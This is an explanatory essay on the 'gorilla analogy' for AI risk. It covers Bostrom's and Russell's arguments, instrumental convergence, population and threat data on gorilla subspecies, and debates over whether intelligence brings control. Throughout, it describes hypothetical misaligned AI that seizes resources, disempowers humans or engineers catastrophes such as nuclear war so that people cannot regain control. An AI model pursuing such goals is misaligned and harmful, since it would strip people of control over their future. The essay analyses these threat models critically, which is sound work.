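# Would a dominant AI compete with people for resources? The gorilla analogy and its critics

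## What does the gorilla analogy claim?

The gorilla analogy compares humanity's possible future with artificial intelligence (AI) to gorillas' present situation with people. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet they are endangered, and their survival depends far more on what people do with forests, guns and conservation money than on anything gorillas do. People have this power because they are more intelligent, and few who use it wish gorillas harm. Some researchers infer that if people build machines much more intelligent than themselves, humanity could end up in the gorillas' position.

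Writers on AI risk often merge the gorilla analogy with a separate argument about resources. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more land, energy and matter, so a powerful AI might take these for its own ends, and people need them to live. The gorilla analogy is about who would hold power over whom, while the resource argument is about what a powerful machine would have reason to take.

### The wording

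The best-known version is in the preface to *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014). Bostrom traces human dominance to a modest advantage in general intelligence, which compounded over generations into language, technology and complex societies. He writes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that if machine brains came to surpass human ones, "the fate of our species would depend on the actions of the machine superintelligence". A superintelligence is an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field that matters. Fitch uses nearly the same definition in *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Bostrom.

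Bostrom's sentence is about dependence and leaves open whether the outcome would be good or bad. He immediately adds that people, since they build the machines, could in principle build one that protects human values. Press coverage made the claim stronger. In an article reproduced on the Oxford Martin School's website, a journalist describes humanity as stalked by an agent that sees nothing wrong with imprisoning people or wrecking their surroundings. That may happen, but the conclusion requires premises beyond dependence.

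The computer scientist Stuart Russell named the comparison. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he writes that gorillas have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". His "gorilla problem" is the question of "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world that also contains substantially more intelligent machines. This is a higher standard than the one in Bostrom's sentence. A gorilla in a well-run reserve may have a good fate, with a long and comfortable life, but it has neither supremacy nor much autonomy. Even if a superintelligence kept people safe and fed, they might still have lost what mattered by Russell's standard.

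Russell also remarks that the gorilla's ancestors created the human lineage about ten million years ago, "accidentally, to be sure". The remark illustrates a species producing its own successor, but it matches the biology only loosely. The last common ancestor, which Southern Cross University dates to about the same time, was as much the ancestor of humans as of gorillas, and gorillas did not design humans.

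### Before the gorillas

The worry is older than the electronic computer. Russell finds a first hint of it in 1847, when Richard Thornton, the editor of a religious journal, wondered whether calculating machines might one day mend their own defects and produce ideas beyond human understanding. Samuel Butler developed the theme in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), set in a country that has banned machinery after a civil war. The novel's anti-machinists already compare people with animals, fearing that humans will come to rank "no higher in comparison with [machines], than the beasts of the field with ourselves". Their opponents answer that machines are only extra human limbs. Butler seems to have been undecided about who was right.

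In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Alan Turing reasoned that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers because they would not die and could sharpen their wits on each other. He concluded that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control", as in the novel *Erewhon*. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good added a mechanism he called an intelligence explosion, in which machines clever enough to design better machines would set off a run of improvements that left human ability far behind. This mechanism explains how machines could come to surpass people by as much as people surpass gorillas, rather than levelling off near human ability.

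### Four premises

Stated in full, the analogy has four parts.

1. Humans dominate gorillas because humans are more intelligent.
2. The fate of gorillas therefore depends on what humans choose to do.
3. Humans harm gorillas mostly through indifference and through wanting the same places and materials for other uses, and seldom through hatred.
4. An AI could come to stand to humans as humans stand to gorillas.

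The claim that intelligence put humans in charge is less simple than it looks. Bostrom's own account involves language, tools and social organisation. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, a web essay, lists technology, strength of numbers and cunning as the ways people hold off stronger animals. If "intelligence" is shorthand for all of these, a machine could be brilliant at reasoning and still lack much of what made humans dominant.

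Dependence does not entail harm. People with the power to clear a forest can also use that power to protect it as a park. To get from dependence to danger, the analogy needs a further claim about motives. It relies on indifference, which means having no preference about what happens to someone, whereas a hostile agent wants the harm. Writing in the *New York Times*, Russell (2019) worries about a machine that is very good at achieving an objective people gave it, not the film plot in which a robot becomes conscious and decides to hate humans.

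People who clear gorilla habitat often know that gorillas live there, and an AI could likewise be indifferent to people while understanding that it harms them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding that it was causing problems for people. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), replies that the machine may understand this, but if its objective leaves out the things that people are losing, it has no reason to count the loss as a problem. Brooks has a point about what a capable machine would know, but knowing that it was hurting people wouldn't by itself make the machine care.

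The argument depends on whether the relation between people and gorillas would also hold between AI and people. That would require a dominant AI, meaning an AI, or a group of AIs acting together, that people could not stop from doing what it chose to do. Superintelligence is neither sufficient nor necessary for dominance. People might still be able to switch off a superintelligent machine that had no allies, no money and no access to the outside world, and they might be unable to stop a large number of merely competent systems acting together. The first three premises could all be true of gorillas even if no AI ever became dominant.

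Russell gives the comparison limited weight on its own. If it were all we had to go on, he writes, the only plausible response would be to ban work on general-purpose AI, and he doubts that a ban would work. He asks instead why making better AI might be bad, and answers with what he calls the King Midas problem. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got his wish, and starved. An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from those its designers or users intended. Russell's example is a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible, which gives tumours to the whole human population because that is the quickest way to run drug trials. In his view, solving the Midas problem would also solve the gorilla problem, because a machine whose aims matched people's would never come into conflict with them. He therefore uses the analogy to describe a position people might be in,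 but his reason for fearing that position is misalignment.

### What there is to lose

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down the AI systems that shape their future. Most published definitions also concern people's power over AI systems. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and complain that even authors who discuss its loss at length seldom define it. They point out that a farmer who cannot cook will go hungry even after a great harvest. On this view, people need to protect their ability to get food, shelter and company, and power over any given machine is useful only as far as it helps them do so.

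They then ask what an individual, a group or humanity as a whole needs to be in control. It must be able to set and change goals. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way. The parts of the system it relies on must also have compatible enough goals. Control can fail at any of these points, and it comes in degrees. People may lose control over small matters but keep it over large ones, or one group may lose it while another does not.

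Whether gorillas had control to lose depends on which of the two definitions is used. Gorillas never directed or corrected people, so in the usual sense they had none. In the sense that Chin and colleagues propose, they did have some, because a group that could feed and range where it liked loses that ability when a road cuts through its forest. This can happen without anyone trying to govern the gorillas. Chin and colleagues say that disruption by AI can likewise make people lose control without any AI gaining it, and that systems far below superintelligence can cause such disruption.

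This makes the danger easier to reach than the gorilla comparison suggests. But the same authors say that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time, so their concept also covers a great many ordinary failures. A person locked out of a bank account by faulty software has lost some control in their sense, but is nowhere near the position of a gorilla. The analogy is about the extreme case, in which a species loses control over its whole future and cannot undo the loss.

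### The resource argument without gorillas

The other argument doesn't depend on a comparison with animals. More energy, matter, land or computing power would help an AI reach almost any goal. This claim rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as survival and resources. People live on some of these resources, and their bodies are made of some of them. If the AI's goal gives no weight to people, the AI has a reason to take what they use and no reason of its own to leave it to them.

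Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, summed up the argument in 2008 by writing that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". In the article on the Oxford Martin School's website, Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would have a motive to get rid of people because they might switch it off, and another because it could use the material they use, "including our bodies, our homes and our food". The second motive doesn't depend on the first, so it would remain even if the machine had made itself impossible to switch off.

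Russell gives a less fanciful example. Someone asks a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it develops a catalyst that does so quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. People suffocate because the machine used oxygen they needed. Transpolitica instead compares an AI's resources to money. People want very different things from life, but nearly all of them can see that money would help, and an AI would see the same about memory, processing power and security. The essay quotes Russell's gorilla passage near the top but makes this argument later, without mentioning gorillas again.

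The resource argument therefore doesn't depend on the gorilla analogy. Someone could reject the analogy, perhaps because they think humans came out on top through numbers or luck, and still accept the resource argument. But that argument is incomplete, because an AI with a motive to take things is little threat if people can stop it. The analogy, in turn, doesn't show that a powerful AI would want what people have. An AI with complete power over humanity might leave people alone because it wanted very little or could easily find what it wanted elsewhere. Bostrom would still be right that the fate of our species depended on the AI, but the fear of competition would be mistaken.

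### Ants, horses, chimpanzees and a second species

Writers have swapped the gorilla for other animals, and each animal emphasizes something different. The ant version is mostly about indifference. Stephen Hawking, answering questions from the public in 2015, imagined someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without disliking ants. The example is easy to accept because hardly anyone cares about ants, while many people care about gorillas and pay to protect them. But it is less useful for arguing that AI would drive people extinct, since people have destroyed countless anthills and ants remain abundant.

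The horse analogy is about usefulness. People kept huge numbers of horses while horses did work that nothing else did as cheaply, and far fewer once engines took over. *Superintelligence* opens its discussion of wages and unemployment under the heading "Of horses and men", in a chapter on futures with many competing powers. People could lose their economic role in this way without any single AI becoming dominant. Horses also appear on the other side of the debate. Russell reports that an AI researcher argued that horses have superhuman strength, yet nobody demands proof that they are safe. Russell answers that strength was never what put one species in charge of another.

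A more serious objection comes from Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who holds that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning it would be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees' survival depends on human decisions. The reply works against the claim that no ranking is possible, but it does not establish which dimensions matter for power.

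The phrase "second intelligent species" comes from *The Economist*'s review of Bostrom's book. In a series of essays from 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo later made what he called the second species argument. He supposes that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that their goals will conflict with human ones, and that they will consequently gain control of humanity's future. Ngo states assumptions that readers of the gorilla comparison can make without noticing. Humans plainly have aims of their own, but an argument about AI has to establish that an AI would also have aims, on a scale that mattered.

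Russell was still using animal comparisons in September 2026, when he told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that chimpanzees could not say how humans might make them extinct, because they cannot comprehend things like nuclear weapons. He said people facing a superintelligence might likewise fail to understand the danger until it was too late. He added that an AI system would have no incentive to cause a catastrophe after which governments could shut down the AI industry, so any catastrophe it planned would leave people unable to regain control.

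It is hard to know how much weight to give a danger that nobody can conceive of, because nobody can check it. Russell went on to describe dangers that people can understand, such as an AI that tricks two countries into nuclear war or one that controls chemical factories and armies of robots. His chimpanzee example supports a narrower claim, that people's failure to think of a way an AI could defeat them is weak evidence that no such way exists.

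## What have humans done to gorillas?

There are two gorilla species, western and eastern, each with two subspecies, and people have treated the four subspecies very differently. Western lowland gorillas make up nearly 99 per cent of all gorillas, and their numbers are falling. Mountain gorillas, which tourists pay to visit, number about a thousand and are the only subspecies known to be increasing. Arguments based on how humans have treated gorillas should therefore specify the subspecies.

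| Subspecies | Latest estimate | Trend | Red List status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western lowland | 361,900 (for 2013) | Down 2.7% a year, 2005–2013 | Critically Endangered |
| Grauer's | 6,800 (published 2021) | Down about 60% in some 20 years | Critically Endangered |
| Cross River | About 300 | Not known to be rising | Critically Endangered |
| Mountain | 1,063 (counts of 2015–2018) | Rising | Endangered |

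The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps a register of extinction risk called the Red List. In 2018 it moved the mountain gorilla out of Critically Endangered, the list's highest category for wild animals, but left the other three gorilla subspecies there, according to Discover Wildlife's *Mountain gorillas no longer Critically Endangered*.

### How the counts work

Western lowland gorillas live in dense forest across a huge area, so researchers count their nests. Each weaned gorilla builds a new one every night. *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees* (Strindberg, Maisels and colleagues, 2018) combined surveys from 59 sites in five countries, which took 61,000 person-days of fieldwork. It converted nest counts into gorilla numbers using known rates of nest building and decay, and used a statistical model to estimate how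 many gorillas lived between the sites. Its total has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 303,000 to 460,000, well above the earlier estimate of 150,000 to 250,000, but only because earlier researchers had not allowed for unsurveyed land. The same model shows a loss of about 87,000 gorillas between 2005 and 2013. *African great ape populations by range country* gives a likely further fall of 13 per cent by the end of 2018, which is about what five more years at the old rate of decline would produce.

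Grauer's gorilla lives only in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), where war has made surveys dangerous. Plumptre, Nixon and colleagues (2016), in *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate*, planned to visit 120 randomly chosen squares of forest but reached only 40. They filled the gaps with patrol records from park rangers and local villagers, and estimated that 3,800 gorillas remained (range 1,280 to 9,050), down from 16,900 in the mid-1990s. Plumptre, Kirkby and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Grauer's gorilla (Gorilla beringei graueri) and other primate populations*, raised the estimate to 6,800. WCS's *New Study Offers Hope for Critically Endangered Gorillas* attributes the increase to surveyors reaching forest they could not reach before, not to population growth.

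Figures for the Cross River gorilla, which lives on the border between Nigeria and Cameroon, are rougher still. CMS, the UN convention on migratory species, gives a total of about 300. The *Abundance Annex* to a 2024 survey of the world's apes lists no more than 50 animals at any site, and some of its counts date from 2006–2008.

### Hunting, disease and land

Hunting is the most widespread threat to gorillas. Berggorilla's *The APES Atlas*, which summarises reports from 70 gorilla sites between 2015 and 2025, ranks it ahead of logging, agriculture and mining. The ranking is based on how many sites report a threat rather than how many gorillas it kills. But HuffPost reported in 2016 that the IUCN also blamed illegal hunting for most of the eastern gorilla's decline.

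Most of this hunting is for meat. Strindberg and colleagues describe city dwellers who like the taste of wild meat and pay a premium for it. Gorillas are easy to kill with guns because they move on the ground in stable groups, and the adult male risks himself to defend the others. Hunters kill gorillas deliberately but need not hate them. They want the gorilla's body, so they aren't competing with gorillas for something both want. This is closer to Yudkowsky's remark that people are made of atoms an AI could use than to a dispute over land.

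Ebola has also killed many gorillas, though nobody intended these deaths and people did not obviously cause them. The worst outbreaks killed 90 to 95 per cent of the apes in an area. Cannon (2018), in *More gorillas and chimpanzees living in Central Africa's forests than thought*, cites a paper in *Science* that put the toll of one outbreak at 5,000 gorillas. But people affect how well a population recovers. Strindberg and colleagues cite an estimate that full recovery takes 75 to 131 years without hunting, and they think a population may never fully recover if hunting is uncontrolled.

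The harm people do to gorillas by accident is easiest to see among mountain gorillas. CMS notes that people in their region don't eat primates. But poachers set wire snares for antelope and other game, and the snares also catch gorillas. People, including tourists who have paid to see the gorillas, also pass diseases to them.

Clearing forest for farms is competition in the ordinary sense, because people and gorillas need the same ground. The resource argument about AI brings this kind of harm to mind, but it does not seem to have been the main cause of decline where most gorillas live. Strindberg and colleagues warned that large palm oil plantations would be catastrophic, but when they wrote, governments had allocated less than 1 per cent of the range to palm oil. Selective logging, which removes some trees and leaves the rest, can even suit gorillas, because the herbs they eat grow in the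 gaps. In one landscape in northern Congo, *Monitoring Great Ape and Elephant Abundance at Large Spatial Scales* found the most gorillas in Pokola, a logging concession, at about four per square kilometre, compared with 1.65 across the whole landscape.

Logging roads are more dangerous to gorillas than the logging itself, because hunters use them. In places without guards, Strindberg and colleagues' model predicts 55 per cent more nests at 25 kilometres from a road than at half a kilometre. Where there are guards, gorillas are more common near roads. The model predicts 52 per cent fewer nests in an unguarded forest 25 kilometres from a road than in a guarded forest beside a road. These are correlations, and governments may have posted guards where gorillas were already plentiful. Still, hunting explains the pattern better than the loss of trees does.

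War brought several of these causes together. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, refugees fled into what is now the DRC, and civil war began there in 1996. Armed groups took over small mines deep in the forest, and the miners and fighters killed gorillas for food. Plumptre and colleagues (2016) found that gorilla density in the lowland part of Kahuzi-Biega National Park had fallen by 87 per cent since the mid-1990s. Over the same period, the area that gorillas occupied in the park and a neighbouring reserve shrank by about 30 per cent, so loss of range cannot explain most of the fall.

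Every country with wild gorillas forbids killing them, but much of the killing is done by people their governments could not or did not stop. Many people who live beside the parks are extremely poor, as the head of a gorilla charity told the World Economic Forum (2018). When Bostrom writes that the gorillas' fate depends on humans, those humans include ministers, rangers, hunters and shoppers, who want different things, so gorillas can decline even though most people would prefer them to survive.

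### The recovery of the mountain gorilla

Mountain gorillas live in two separate forests, one on the Virunga volcanoes, where Rwanda, Uganda and the DRC meet, and the other in Uganda's Bwindi and the adjoining Sarambwe reserve in the DRC. Censuses in the Virungas counted 242 gorillas in 1981, 480 in 2010 and 604 in 2015–2016, according to CGIAR's *Critically endangered mountain gorilla population grows despite threats to forest habitat* (2018). UC Davis' *Mountain Gorilla Numbers on the Rise* gives 400 for Bwindi in 2011 and 459 for Bwindi and Sarambwe in 2018. The latest counts total 1,063.

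The total of 1,063 comes from counts in 2015 and 2018, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026), though allAfrica's *Mountain Gorilla Population Rises to 1,063 Amid Calls to End Illegal Tracking* (2026) presents it as a new increase. A Ugandan official told Xinhua that preliminary data from a newer census showed growth, but that the results were not yet ready. Sources also differ on how many mountain gorillas there were before the recovery. The Guardian's *Gorillas on the Rise* gives barely 250 in the 1970s and 1980s, which seems to be the number for the Virungas alone. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) gives fewer than 620 for the whole subspecies in the 1980s.

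IGCP's *First Sweep of the Mountain Gorilla Census Wrapped* describes how census teams search the whole forest twice and collect dung so that a laboratory can tell individuals apart by their DNA. The overlap between the two searches helps researchers estimate how many animals both missed, which can be a large number. The Conversation's *We don't know how many mountain gorillas live in the wild* reports that each search in Bwindi missed more than half the groups and solitary animals, and concludes that past counts there can't establish whether the population grew. Better counting is a much less plausible explanation for the Virunga population's rise to two and a half times its 1981 figure.

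In the Virungas, rangers patrol for poachers and remove snares, vets treat sick and injured gorillas in the wild, and the three governments work together across their borders. Trackers also get many groups used to people and then follow them every day. *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (2011), by Martha Robbins and colleagues, compared these groups with others that had only conventional protection. Between 1967 and 2008, the groups followed daily grew by 4.1 per cent a year, while the others shrank by 0.7 per cent. The researchers thought veterinary care could explain up to 40 per cent of the difference, and attributed most of the rest to better protection from poachers.

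This suggests that leaving gorillas alone in a park may not be enough, at least with many people around it. Even in quieter places they recover slowly. *Population dynamics of western gorillas at Mbeli Bai* (Robbins, Manguette and colleagues, 2022) reports that the number of gorillas at this clearing, in a national park in the Republic of Congo, rose from 101 to 226 over 25 years. Much of the increase came from gorillas moving in. The underlying growth was only 0.7 per cent a year, and the margin of error included a decline.

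Tourists pay for a good deal of the mountain gorillas' protection. In 2017 the Rwanda Development Board doubled the price of a permit to visit a gorilla group to $1,500. The World Economic Forum reports that Rwanda sets aside 10 per cent of the park's entrance fees for people who live nearby, and Uganda also shares gorilla income with local people. The Ugandan official who spoke to Xinhua said this money had helped people see gorillas more as a livelihood and less as a threat. Conservation charities also pay for protection, and the IGCP, a coalition of three of them, leads the census in Bwindi (IGCP, 2025).

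Other people suffered losses they had not chosen. When Uganda made Bwindi a national park in 1991, it evicted the Batwa, who had lived off the forest. Plumptre and colleagues (2016) report that insecurity in the eastern DRC had killed more than 150 park rangers in 20 years, though those rangers were protecting other wildlife as well as Grauer's gorillas.

People's motives were mixed. Some campaigned for gorillas long before there was much money in it, and tourists pay to see them because they like them. But protection came late, when a few hundred mountain gorillas were left, and people control the conditions they live in. They have about 800 square kilometres of habitat, and many get daily visits from people, who can infect them. Their protection also depends on peace. In 2025 Mongabay reported that poaching was getting worse in the parts of Virunga National Park held by M23 rebels. The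 number of gorillas saved is also small. Between 2005 and 2013, the western lowland gorilla population fell each year by about ten times the total number of mountain gorillas.

The recovery shows that a dominant species can choose to reverse some of the harm it has done. But the recovery depended on human affection and curiosity, which an AI might not share.

### Other wild animals

Few species attract as much sympathy as gorillas, so mammals in general are a useful comparison. *The Global Biomass of Wild Mammals* (Greenspoon et al., 2023) estimates that all wild land mammals together weigh about 20 million tonnes. Humans weigh about 390 million tonnes and their livestock about 630 million. Wild sea mammals, mostly whales, weigh roughly 40 million tonnes.

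In *The Biomass Distribution on Earth* (2018), Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated that the total mass of wild mammals, on land and at sea, is about a sixth of what it was before humans began to reduce it. The mass of all mammals has meanwhile roughly quadrupled, because there are so many more people and farm animals. People took food and land from wild mammals and used the land to support a far greater weight of mammals than before.

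Ecologists measure part of this as the human appropriation of net primary production, which is the share of the land's potential yearly plant growth that people harvest, burn or prevent by changing how the land is used. Haberl and colleagues (2007) put it at about 24 per cent for 2000. Krausmann and colleagues (2013) found that it rose from 13 per cent in 1910 to 25 per cent in 2005, while the human population grew about fourfold and the amount taken per person roughly halved.

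Animals have fared very differently under this pressure. White-tailed deer and wild boar, which do well around farms, are among the largest contributors to the total mass of wild land mammals. Cattle are abundant because people eat them and drink their milk, so a large population doesn't show that a species is treated well.

Extinction has been much less common than decline. According to the Red List, fewer than 100 of roughly 6,000 mammal species have died out since 1500, although about a quarter of the rest are threatened. All four gorilla subspecies survive. Five centuries is a short time, and the small, scattered population of Cross River gorillas may not last. But the record so far does not support the claim that a species usually dies out when a more intelligent one dominates it.

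The evidence supports the claim about dependence much better. For the Green Status assessment that Senckenberg describes, more than 60 experts helped judge how eastern gorillas would fare with and without conservation. They concluded that Grauer's gorillas would probably decline rapidly if people reduced their efforts, and that the mountain gorillas' gains could quickly be reversed. The evidence also supports the claim that people do most of the harm without hatred, usually because they want meat, minerals, timber or farmland. It gives less support to the idea that the harm comes mainly from taking land, since hunters have killed a great many gorillas in forests that are still standing.

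## Does greater intelligence bring control?

People are more intelligent than gorillas and control what happens to them, but intelligence may not be the reason for that control. A reader commenting on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, notes that our species is some 200,000 years old, yet farming goes back only about 12,000 years and writing about 5,000. Another reader answers that even early humans depended on cooking and grinding their food, skills they had to learn from each other, so they already differed from apes. On either view, people's power over other species has grown greatly in the last few thousand years, while their brains have changed little.

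How humans gained control matters for the claim that an AI could come to have the kind of power over humans that humans have over gorillas. If people gained control because they had better brains, one would expect a machine that thought better than people to gain control in turn. If they gained it through accumulated knowledge and organisation, the machine would need a large advantage in those too.

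### Language, culture and cooperation

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding lists three ways individual people differ from chimpanzees. People can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from others, and cooperate much more within their own group. Together these traits produce cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps what earlier ones worked out and adds to it.

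People rely on knowledge inherited from others more than they tend to notice. Most people can learn mathematics, but few could have invented Arabic numerals. A reader of the LessWrong post, drawing on Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, mentions European explorers who died in places where local people knew how to live. Some isolated groups even lost the ability to make boats when their numbers fell too low, though their brains had not changed.

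Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, report that researchers once disagreed about whether other apes have culture but now largely agree that they do, because groups of the same species have different habits that genes and surroundings don't fully explain. Researchers still dispute how human culture differs, and teaching is one possible difference. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* reports little evidence that apes teach explicitly, since adults mostly let the young watch. Kalan and Tennie do classify as teaching some cases in which one chimpanzee is left worse off while another learns from it. But only humans have built up technology over many generations.

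### Young children and apes on the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared two explanations of what makes human thinking distinctive. If people simply have more general intelligence, young children should outperform apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. If people have evolved special skills for learning from their group, children should outperform apes on social tasks first.

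The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. In the physical tasks, they had to keep track of hidden rewards, compare quantities and judge which tools would do a job. In the social tasks, they had to copy a solution, follow someone's gaze or pointing, and work out what a person was trying to do. The table shows the share of correct responses.

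| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

Children and chimpanzees tied overall on the physical tasks, while children scored about twice as high on the social ones. Children did beat both ape species on three physical tasks that required them to judge cause and effect before acting. Herrmann and colleagues concede that humans may therefore be especially good at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

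The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the tie doesn't mean that adults of the two species reason equally well about objects. Herrmann and colleagues argue that children begin with much the same physical reasoning as apes and an unusual ability to absorb what others know, and that culture then supplies much of the rest.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, argue that such comparisons between apes and children can't separate evolution from upbringing. Experimenters tested the apes in cages and the children outside them, and the children had far more practice with human gestures. In an earlier study of pointing, the two apes raised by people did about as well as the children. Herrmann and colleagues found that bolder apes did no better on the social tasks, so shyness is unlikely to explain the gap, but experience still could. If Leavens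 and colleagues are right, upbringing accounts for even more of the gap on these tasks, and inborn ability for less.

Other researchers have since given the tests to many more animals. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* found no general rise in ability from baboons and macaques to apes, although apes have larger brains. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found that ravens performed similarly to great apes. Nobody could tell from these scores which animal has the most power over the others.

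### Clever animals that do not rule

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* makes the same point about animals in the wild. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but leopards sometimes kill them, and chimpanzees have not reshaped the forest to suit themselves. The post, which is self-described as "underinformed musings", identifies no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in a place controls it. The gorilla analogy therefore relies on a single case, in which one species crossed some threshold that the others did not.

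There may be another threshold above us. Readers of the post suggest that an AI could cross it because it would not age, could copy itself in seconds or minutes, and could be an expert in every field at once. The author agrees that machines could be much better than people at storing and passing on knowledge, but doubts that this improvement would matter as much as having the ability in the first place.

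Vinding bases an argument on that doubt, holding that the difference between chimpanzees and modern humans is a step from zero to one, which can happen only once. People have symbolic language, which chimpanzees lack, and this has let them develop physics and predict the motion of the planets. They also improve on their ancestors' tools, which chimpanzees do not do, and have built up an economy that uses hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. An AI could have better physics and use more energy, but it would be extending abilities that people already have.

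He concludes that a future AI would not be as far beyond human understanding as people are beyond a chimpanzee's. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says goldfish fail to understand people mainly because goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought. People can think abstractly and already have sciences of mind, so they could understand much about minds more capable than their own. This weakens Russell's comparison with chimpanzees that cannot conceive of nuclear weapons, because people can at least reason about weapons that nobody has built.

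But people can understand the general principles and still fail to predict what will happen. Yudkowsky gives an example in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Someone from 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how a gas's temperature changes with its pressure. People in 1517 had language, books and cumulative technology, so they were well past Vinding's zero. Vinding could answer that physics now has far fewer gaps. That answer is good for planets but weaker for biology or computer security, where people who know the basic laws are still often surprised.

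European empires took land from peoples who had the same brains as Europeans and their own language, trade and technology. Advantages in weapons, ships, organisation and resistance to disease were enough to make this possible. Vinding gives good reason to think the gap between humans and chimpanzees is a poor measure of the gap between AI and humans, but a much smaller gap could still cause people to lose control. He says he is not arguing for complacency.

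His chess example is open to a similar objection. Elo ratings predict chess results from the difference between two players' ratings. A beginner is rated about 300, the best human ever reached 2,882, and estimates put the best possible machine at about 3,600. Vinding takes this to show that the range of human ability is wide and that the room above it is comparatively small. But under the Elo formula, a player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to win 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of the points available in their games. For the gap of about 700 between the best human and the machine, that is less than 2 per cent, so the human would lose almost every game despite being closer in rating to the machine than to a beginner.

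### Can a mind be powerful apart from its surroundings?

Yudkowsky wrote his essay in answer to François Chollet, the creator of Keras, a widely used AI programming tool. Chollet had argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible because intelligence is always part of a larger system. He argued that a brain needs a body, an upbringing, a culture and a problem to solve, and that a gifted child raised alone in the jungle would grow up to be what he calls a hairless ape. The most intelligent people alive do not take over the world, so he saw no reason to expect a machine with a superhuman brain to do so. In his view, civilisation as a whole produces inventions, and software is one part of it.

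Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. They say it belongs to an agent together with its context, because changing the context generally changes how well the agent performs.

Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the real world contains only a small and orderly part of those problems. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next toss at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), which is five in six after four heads and no tails. The rule would be useless in a world where the past was no guide to the future, but it works for a coin with any fixed bias.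 A human can spot more complicated patterns than the rule can, and a machine might spot more than a human. People could walk on the Moon, where none of their ancestors had lived, because enough of what they had learned on Earth still held there.

His other replies are about what an AI would have that a lone human genius does not.

- **Culture.** An AI does not start in the jungle. It can take in human knowledge from the Internet. The Go program AlphaGo learned from a store of human games, and its successor AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human players after three days of playing against itself.
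- **Copying.** Every newborn person has to learn from scratch, while a program's knowledge can be copied whole.
- **Speed.** A machine might think a million times faster than a person. Yudkowsky accepts that waiting for experiments would use up much of the gain, but not all of it.
- **Coordination.** In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online, with four chess masters to lead them. Yudkowsky thinks people combine their brainpower badly because speech is slow, and that parts of a machine could do much better.

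The arguments from culture and copying are the most convincing. Chollet's jungle child lacks human culture, which an AI trained on human writing has in abundance. The games are weaker evidence because Go, unlike science and politics, has fixed rules and lets a program easily play millions of games and learn at once who won. Vinding adds in *When Machines Improve Machines* that AlphaZero, a later program, became superhuman at Go, chess and shogi with less than 24 hours of practice at each, but only after decades of work on hardware and years of work on algorithms. Kasparov's win shows that a crowd can be bad at choosing chess moves, but crowds are good at many things that one person can't do at all, such as running a port.

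Yudkowsky's reply about geniuses is also persuasive. All human brains have nearly the same design, so we can infer little about a mind of a different size and speed from the fact that Einstein did not rule the world. His example does suggest that being outstanding at physics is different from being good at gaining power.

Chollet's argument is strongest against the idea that an isolated machine could gain supremacy by thinking alone. It is much weaker if people have connected the AI to their banks, laboratories and power stations, because the AI would then have the surroundings he says intelligence needs.

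### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

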